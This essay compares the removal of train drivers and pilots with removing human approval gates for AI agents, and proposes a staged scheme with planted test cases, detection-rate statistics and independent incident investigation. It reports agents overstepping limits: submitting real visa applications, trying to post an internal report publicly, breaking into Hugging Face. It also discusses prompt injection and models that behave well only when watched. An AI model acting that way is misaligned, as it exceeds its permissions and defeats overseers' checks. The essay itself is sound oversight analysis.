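Regulators usually approve a particular system for a particular use. Nuremberg's authority had to approve a new type of train before it could carry passengers, even though the line already ran without drivers. McLucas and colleagues thought the Boeing 757 could be safe with two pilots but would not prejudge its certification. They also asked the FAA to develop procedures for certifying cockpit software and monitoring changes to it.

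Even a proved system is eventually replaced. Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris* reports that the company has replaced the line's old automation system under a contract awarded in 2018. The proofs of the 1990s and the operating record of the software they covered are not evidence for the new system.

Washington's safety commission agreed to automatic driving one line at a time, but many of the overruns came from one type of railcar that ran on several lines. Deciding separately for each type of car might have exposed the problem earlier. Waymo departs further from the pattern, because its permits specify areas and types of road while its software keeps changing.

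### Where the accidents came from

Two crashes fit the idea that accidents come from hazards nobody listed or from neglected maintenance. Yokohama's designers had not considered a dead direction wire, and Washington's technicians did not know about a test that would have found the faulty track section. Engineers had known about the Washington hazard since 2005, which shows that listing a hazard is not enough to prevent a crash.

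Waymo's recent failures do not fit the pattern. The rules about stopping for school buses and staying out of closed lanes are well known, and Waymo's cars broke them again after the company had issued corrections for both problems. The Osaka case and Rio Tinto's three derailments cannot be classified because there is no adequate public account of their causes.

None of the accidents came from a hazard that engineers had proved absent. But only Paris relied on such proofs, so this is weak evidence about proof in general.

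### The cases nobody hears about

All of these patterns are harder to interpret because systems that never win approval usually leave little public record. Suppose 20 railways apply to run unattended trains, all 20 have ATP, and regulators approve 10. Someone who studies only the approved railways will find ATP on every one and may conclude that it won them approval, even though the ten rejected railways had it too. To find out which evidence made the difference, they would need to compare the approved applications with the rejected ones.

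Accidents bias the table in the other direction. Two of its four unattended urban railways had serious crashes, but they were included largely for that reason, so the proportion doesn't show how often such lines crash. The Japan Transport Safety Board also had reason to examine Yokohama's design in detail after people were hurt, whereas a line that runs for years without an accident may have the same kind of weakness without anyone looking for it.

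London is a rare case of a failed proposal whose details are public. CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly, states leaked TfL report* describes a study by Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, that put the capital cost of converting the whole Underground to driverless operation at more than £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would have reduced the net cost to £5.6 billion. TfL has since stopped investigating driverless trains because of the cost, according to Cunningham's *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024).

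The proposal failed before anyone had to judge a safety case for the converted network, so London's decision is not evidence that unattended trains there would have been unsafe. The leaked study predicted some improvement in safety.

### Money

RATP wanted to convert line 1 mainly to improve service and reduce costs. Churchill writes that incidents such as people on the track and blocked doors had risen 75% in ten years. Fourtune and colleagues expected lost service to fall from 2.5% to less than 0.5%. Unattended trains would also let RATP add service for an unexpected event with an hour's notice instead of three months'. The extra investment would pay for itself in less than ten years.

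Safety was among the reasons too, but platform doors would have prevented falls and suicides with drivers aboard as well.

The timing of equipment replacement also mattered. In its 2003 feasibility study, RATP recommended line 1 because it was the only line where the existing equipment for every part of the future automatic system was due for replacement. The leaked London study similarly found driverless trains "reasonable value for money" as part of a wider upgrade of the line and its trains. A railway may therefore remove its drivers because its signalling is due for replacement, even if the safety evidence was just as good ten years earlier.

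Staff savings are the most obvious financial motive. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, an analysis of data from 23 metro lines, suggests that unattended running could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. Wage savings depended on whether the remaining staff earned more. Two metros estimated an annual return of 10% to 15% on the investment, but there was little evidence about the financial effects.

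Promoters can make such figures sound more certain than they are. METRO Magazine's *The case for driverless trains by the numbers* (2015) lists "a 70% savings in staff", which is the top of that range. Washington was then bringing automatic driving back to some rush-hour trains on the Red Line, but this did not last.

### Labour agreements and politics

In the United States, unions and airlines negotiated over the third seat of the Boeing 737 for more than a decade after the FAA had certified the aircraft for two people. McLucas and colleagues list the main disputes:

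- In 1970, arbitrators gave United a crew of three for the whole of its next union contract.
- In 1971, an arbitrator let Aloha, a Hawaiian airline, fly with two because it had light traffic and fair weather.
- In 1976, Frontier's pilots accepted a contract that removed the third pilot.
- In 1977, pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike when the company cut the crew to two. A presidential board settled the strike in 1979, and the crew stayed at two.

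These airlines flew the same type of aircraft, so evidence about the aircraft alone cannot explain why their crews differed. Safety was still a factor, because the arbitrators considered how difficult each airline's routes were.

McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that unions cared only about jobs and airlines only about profit. They argued that an airline that removed someone it needed would have accidents and lose passengers. This argument is convincing when the danger would soon become obvious, but less convincing for a small increase in a rare kind of accident. An airline might not detect that increase for years, while saving a salary on every flight.

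Political pressure can favour or oppose removing operators. *TfL rejects driverless trains* (Talora, 2022) reports that a government funding deal in London required TfL to help "develop the evidence required to make a strong case" for investing in driverless trains. That wording set the desired conclusion before anyone had collected the evidence. But two months later, TfL's commissioner told the London Assembly that he saw no prospect of driverless trains in the short or medium term.

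Passengers may prefer to keep the operator. A Europe's Rail survey of 519 passengers across Europe found strong acceptance of GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly less of GoA4. Passengers worried about safety, the absence of staff, reliability and cybersecurity. A railway might reasonably keep staff aboard to reassure them, but that would not show that the trains need staff to run safely.

### Did the evidence come first?

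Companies usually decided to automate for business reasons and then gathered the evidence they needed to get permission. RATP's board approved the conversion of line 1 in April 2004, almost two years before it began testing platform doors and more than seven years before the first automatic trains carried passengers. When President Reagan ordered the review of the DC-9-80's crew, the FAA had already certified the plane and Douglas was building it.

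This order is reasonable as long as somebody can still refuse or delay permission when the evidence is poor. Evidence clearly affected the outcome in three cases. Nuremberg opened U3 about two years late because the train control system was not ready. Washington's commission refused to let the transit authority extend automatic driving to a second line until it had addressed the commission's questions about overruns. California withdrew permission for Waymo's driverless cars to use freeways.

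The European decision on single pilots is harder to interpret. AFM.aero writes that EASA paused its work after strong opposition from unions, while AIN attributes the outcome to the safety research. AIN also reports that EASA announced in January 2025, five months before the final report, that cockpits would have to change. The research had begun in 2021, so the agency could have drawn on earlier results. The unions and the researchers both favoured keeping two pilots at the controls, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone which had more influence.

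Yokohama's second fleet is the clearest failure, because the governor approved the new trains half a year before the companies finished reviewing the design.

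## What AI agents should have to show before approval gates are removed

In most of the railway cases, someone outside the company had to accept the evidence before it could remove the drivers. With AI agents, companies and users mostly decide for themselves when to switch off the approval gate. Railway practice is a useful guide to what they should have to show first, but agents differ from trains in ways that weaken several kinds of evidence.

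### Where the comparison with trains fails

A train runs on a track between known stations, but an agent may get a new kind of task every hour and may deal with an obstacle in a way that nobody planned for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Another agent, working inside Anthropic, could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. A list of hazards for filling in forms or saving reports would probably have left out both actions.

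Stopping an agent is also less reliably safe. If someone halts an energy company's agent halfway through moving 50,000 customers to a new tariff, and the billing system assumes that everyone has moved, half the customers may get the wrong bill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore calls for people to be able to reverse an agent's effects as well as halt it.

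Mathematical proof has the same problem with AI agents as with driverless cars, because nobody can write an exact specification for a task like "deal with this customer's complaint". Engineers might still prove some properties of the software around the agent, such as that the software never releases a payment above a set limit.

Developers replace their models every few months, and a record collected with one model only roughly predicts how the next will perform. Copies of a model also share its faults. A tired driver endangers one train, but a model that misreads a certain kind of instruction may do so in thousands of companies on the same day. A million actions by copies of one model are therefore weaker evidence than a million independent trials.

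Attackers also make a clean record weaker evidence that an agent is safe. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works, whereas a train's brakes face hazards such as wet rails, which aren't chosen to make them fail.

Lastly, an agent may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a train with a cut wire behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching. The Singapore Consensus warns that a model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do or is inclined to do. An approval gate might itself reveal that somebody is watching, and good behaviour with the gate on would then be a poor guide to behaviour with it off.

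### Where the comparison holds

Agents are easier to study than trains because a computer can log every action along with the instruction that led to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. A company could use such logs to count how often people had to step in and to find out why.

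A company can also limit an agent's job by giving it a credential that gives access to only certain records, which is much cheaper than fitting platform doors. Agents are also quicker to test. Nuremberg could test its U2 line only at night, but a company can run thousands of simulated tasks overnight and repeat them with another model. People can often undo what an agent has done if someone kept the earlier version.

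### Existing proposals for graded autonomy

Several proposals grade agents by how independently they work, much as railways grade trains. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They suggest that a third party issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. To get one, a developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level. The certificate would establish how independently the agent acts, but not whether that independence is safe.

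At level A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent takes a consequential action only after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms it. At A3, the agent acts alone within set limits, so removing the approval gate means moving from A2 to A3. The Singapore Consensus recommends "graduated autonomy", in which developers relax approval as agents prove reliable, but gives no figure for how much proof is enough.

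The proposal closest to a railway safety case is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and other financial companies. A company would make a testable claim about each agent as it is set up. The claim states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. In one example, a coding agent may propose a change but not add it to the main code. The claim lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

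Hsu and colleagues also look at how people use the gate. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, they count the agent as working without step-by-step approval, even if its settings require approval.

### A staged scheme

The following scheme is an argument from the railway, airline and taxi cases, not an established standard. A company would go through it separately for each class of action:

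1. Define the class of action.
2. List what the person approving it catches.
3. Supply a substitute for each item on the list.
4. Run the agent with approval, and record what reviewers block.
5. Remove the gate for reversible actions first.
6. Set in advance what will restore it.
7. Examine the evidence again after each change of model.

If the energy company's agent changes customers' records, "correct an address" is a useful class of action because one correction is much like another, but "customer service" is too broad. Correcting a thousand addresses without error provides almost no evidence about how the agent would handle refunds. Hsu and colleagues list 12 classes, from reading data to moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents.

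Companies can easily overextend evidence from one class of work to another. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automatic review would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but its published test results cover only its coding agent, so they are weaker evidence for other kinds of work.

The list of what the approver catches should come from watching reviewers and asking them, as RATP did with its drivers. For the energy company, part of it might look like this:

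| What the approver may notice | Possible substitute |
|---|---|
| The agent has opened the wrong customer's record | Software compares the account number with the one in the request |
| A refund is far too large | The payment system enforces a cap |
| The request looks like fraud | An automatic reviewer, with fraud staff rereading a sample |
| The agent has misunderstood the customer | The customer gets a summary and has a day to object |
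| The same mistake is appearing in many records | Software counts each type of change and pauses the agent if the count jumps |

Approvers cannot see some dangers from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A substitute that matched the approver would miss these dangers too, so the company should add them to the list.

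During the trial with approval, the substitutes should judge every proposed action while a person still makes the decision, so that the company can compare their judgments with the person's. As with Rio Tinto's drivers, the company also has to separate interventions that prevented serious harm from others, such as a reviewer's objection to the wording of a letter.

Starting with reversible actions when removing approval gates limits the damage from mistakes, and may also improve review of the remaining actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire as requests accumulate, so safety is greatest when they see only some of an agent's actions. But an action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A wrong address is easy to correct until a bill goes to the wrong house. The company could hold outgoing letters for a day to leave time to catch such mistakes,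 and it should practise undoing changes before it relies on that ability.

The company also needs to set a limit at which it will restore the gate, which Washington's commission never did for overruns. Suppose the agent makes a million changes a month and the company accepts 10 serious harms per million. If harms occur independently at that rate, 20 or more would occur by chance in about one month in 300, so 20 would be a reasonable limit. Common warning signs, such as a jump in the number of changes that staff have to undo, should have limits too, because they would reveal a problem sooner.

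Restoring the approval gate requires enough people to review the agent's changes. A reviewer who can properly check 500 changes a day gets through about 10,000 a month, so a million changes a month would need about 100 reviewers. Few companies would keep that many in reserve, so most would have to slow the agent down, as Yokohama ran fewer trains when it put staff back on them.

A new model or automatic reviewer can be better overall but worse in some cases. When Anthropic strengthened its reviewer after attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The company using the agent should rerun its tests on every new version before switching. As in the French system for metro software, the depth of the review should depend on whether the change affects the safety argument.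 A spending cap enforced by the payment system needs little new evidence when the model changes, which is a good reason to rely on such limits where possible.

### Ten thousand approved changes

Suppose the energy company's agent makes 10,000 changes, a person approves each one, and none causes serious harm. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3 in 10,000. A million changes a month could therefore still cause 300 serious harms.

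Even that bound holds only while people keep approving the changes. Let p be the share of proposed changes that would cause serious harm, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. Harm then occurs at the rate

p(1 − d)

The clean record limits this product, not p itself, so the more harms the reviewers catch, the less the record shows about the agent. If they catch nothing, p can be at most 3 in 10,000. If they catch 80%, the same record allows p to be as high as 15 in 10,000, because the fifth they miss would be 3 in 10,000. Removing those reviewers without a substitute could then lead to 1,500 harms a month.

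An automatic check that catches a share a of the harmful changes leaves harm at the rate p(1 − a). It is no worse than the reviewer if a is at least d and the agent proposes harmful changes as often as before. If the agent proposes them k times as often, perhaps because nobody corrects it early in a task, the check must satisfy

a ≥ 1 − (1 − d)/k

With d at 80% and k at 2, the check has to catch 90%.

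This keeps the harm per change the same, but total harm can still grow with the number of changes. If the company goes from 10,000 changes a month to a million, the same rate produces 100 times as much harm. To keep the monthly total level with p unchanged, the check could miss only 0.2% of harmful changes, compared with the 20% that reviewers missed. That limit would be too strict if employees used to make the other 990,000 changes by hand, because the harm from their mistakes should be counted in the comparison. If the changes are new work, the company has to weigh the extra harm against the benefit.

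The reviewers' log gives a better estimate than the clean record alone. Suppose the reviewers blocked 8 seriously harmful changes while approving the 10,000, and that d, the share of such changes they catch, is 80%. The agent then proposed about 10 seriously harmful changes, so p, the share of its proposals that are seriously harmful, is about 1 in 1,000. We would expect the reviewers to have approved about 2 of them. The chance that they approved none is e^(−2), or 14%, so the log and the clean record are compatible.

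At a million changes a month, this agent would propose about 1,000 harmful ones, and a check exactly as good as the reviewers would let 200 through. Few companies would accept that, so the equivalence test can be too weak when volume grows. The estimate is rough because, with only 8 blocked changes, p could easily be half or double.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

To measure d, testers can plant harmful changes among the real ones and use software to block any that a reviewer approves. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, and Hsu and colleagues propose it for banks. Airports already do something similar. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require systems that add images of bombs, guns or knives to X-ray pictures of real bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many.

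If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 71% to 87%. The automatic check should be tested on the same cases. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% would take 300 planted changes without a miss, and showing that it misses less than 0.2% would take 1,500.

Planting many harmful changes as tests can make reviewers look better than they are. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. If 1 in 1,000 real changes is harmful and testers plant harmful changes at a rate of 1 in 20, reviewers will probably be more alert than usual. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be more realistic, but collecting 100 planted cases would then take 100,000 changes. Testers could instead keep planting cases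 permanently, so that the extra alertness lasts.

Planted cases also have to be realistic and clearly harmful. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some airport images look artificial, which could make them less useful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Planted cases can't measure what reviewers miss if the reviewers disagree about whether those cases are harmful, so d covers only the clear cases.

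Outsiders should write some of the test cases for an automatic check. In the outside test that Machine Heart describes, Claude Code's reviewer missed far more than in Anthropic's own tests and also blocked 22 of 111 actions that it should have allowed. Tests need harmless cases too, because a check that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate. They should also include tools that fail, because a failed upload or a missing form led the agents described earlier to improvise.

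One measurement of d will not stay valid for long. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved 27.9% of changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, when they also asked for corrections half as often. The agents may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful. Planting cases of constant difficulty would help to show which.

### Who should assess, investigate and decide

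A company that wants to remove a gate has a reason to find its own evidence convincing, so an independent assessor should choose the planted cases and run the tests. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the company only describes its agent. At the middle level it runs its own tests, and at the highest an independent assessor runs them. They leave open who would qualify as an assessor and how to prevent conflicts of interest. The state could approve assessors, as it does for French metros.

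The company that uses the agent should provide the evidence, because it decides which systems the agent can reach. The developer can contribute tests of the model. Hsu and colleagues require a named owner for each agent, which might prevent the kind of confusion over responsibility that occurred in Yokohama.

When an agent does serious damage, someone independent should find out why. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts want a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress for such a board. In Europe, the AI Act makes companies investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require the makers of AI systems to report what they find.

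GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, as well as rules specifying the data that developers must preserve. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

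Public reporting is just as incomplete. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that an official is designing the process. In the EU, reports can go to different bodies depending on who built the agent. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a company whose system runs on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities.

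*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a public database that would record how each failure happened and which control was involved, so that other companies could check for the same weakness. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. The reports should include exposure, meaning how many actions of the same kind the agents took, and cover near misses, such as a harmful change that someone undid in time.

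For the most dangerous classes of action, a regulator should be able to refuse permission or attach conditions, such as a daily limit on the number of actions. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator under White House control. Independence matters, but an auditor without powers can only report a problem, whereas Washington's commission could keep automatic driving off the Green Line until it had answers about the overruns.

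Consulting a regulator about every agent that corrects addresses would be excessive. Existing regulators could handle the actions they already understand, such as bank payments, but they still have work to do. According to Hsu and colleagues, US banking agencies left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing models.

### Would this be too slow?

A review like the one for a substantial change to a French metro takes about five months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast. Delay may also reduce productivity. Anthropic reports that teams using automatic review complete about 25% more code changes, although those teams may have been more productive anyway. If reviewers catch only 14% of dangerous commands and an automatic check catches 89%,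 keeping the old gate for another five months also lets more dangerous commands through.

But agents produce evidence much faster than trains do. At a million changes a month, agents make 10,000 in about seven hours. A company can rerun planted cases on a new model overnight, and needs people mainly to examine the failures. If the automatic check clearly does better than the reviewers on a class of reversible actions, the scheme would let the company quickly remove the approval gate for that class.

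The burden is heavier for a small company, which may never see enough changes to measure anything. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a platform running many agents could prove its shared limits once, and each agent's claim could then rely on them. This would save a lot of work, but an error in the platform's claim would undermine every agent's claim.

For rare and irreversible actions, the process would remain slow because there are few cases to learn from. Keeping a person at the gate would take little of their time, since they would have few requests to consider.

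### Would it give false assurance?

Extensive evidence can persuade people that an agent is safe when it is not, much as Yokohama's reviewers missed the danger of a broken wire despite many design reviews. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that whoever decides on deployment has to understand the system and the argument for its safety, not just receive a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that safety cases for AI need attention throughout a system's life. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably.

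Numbers fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result, such as when an assessor plants 300 harmful changes and finds that 40 were missed. The log of real harms provides a second check on the assessor's figures. A company can still choose convenient test cases or define harm too narrowly, so the assessor should choose the cases and the limits should be public.

The scheme is weakest against an agent that behaves well only while it thinks people are checking. Such an agent could pass every planted test and build up a clean record with the gate on, but p and d would no longer describe its behavior once the gate was off. The Singapore Consensus's guidance on managing agents does not cover agents that effectively pursue the wrong goals. Limits that do not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and backups it cannot reach, would still contain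 some of the damage. Where those limits cannot keep the worst outcome tolerable, a good test record is not enough reason to remove the gate.
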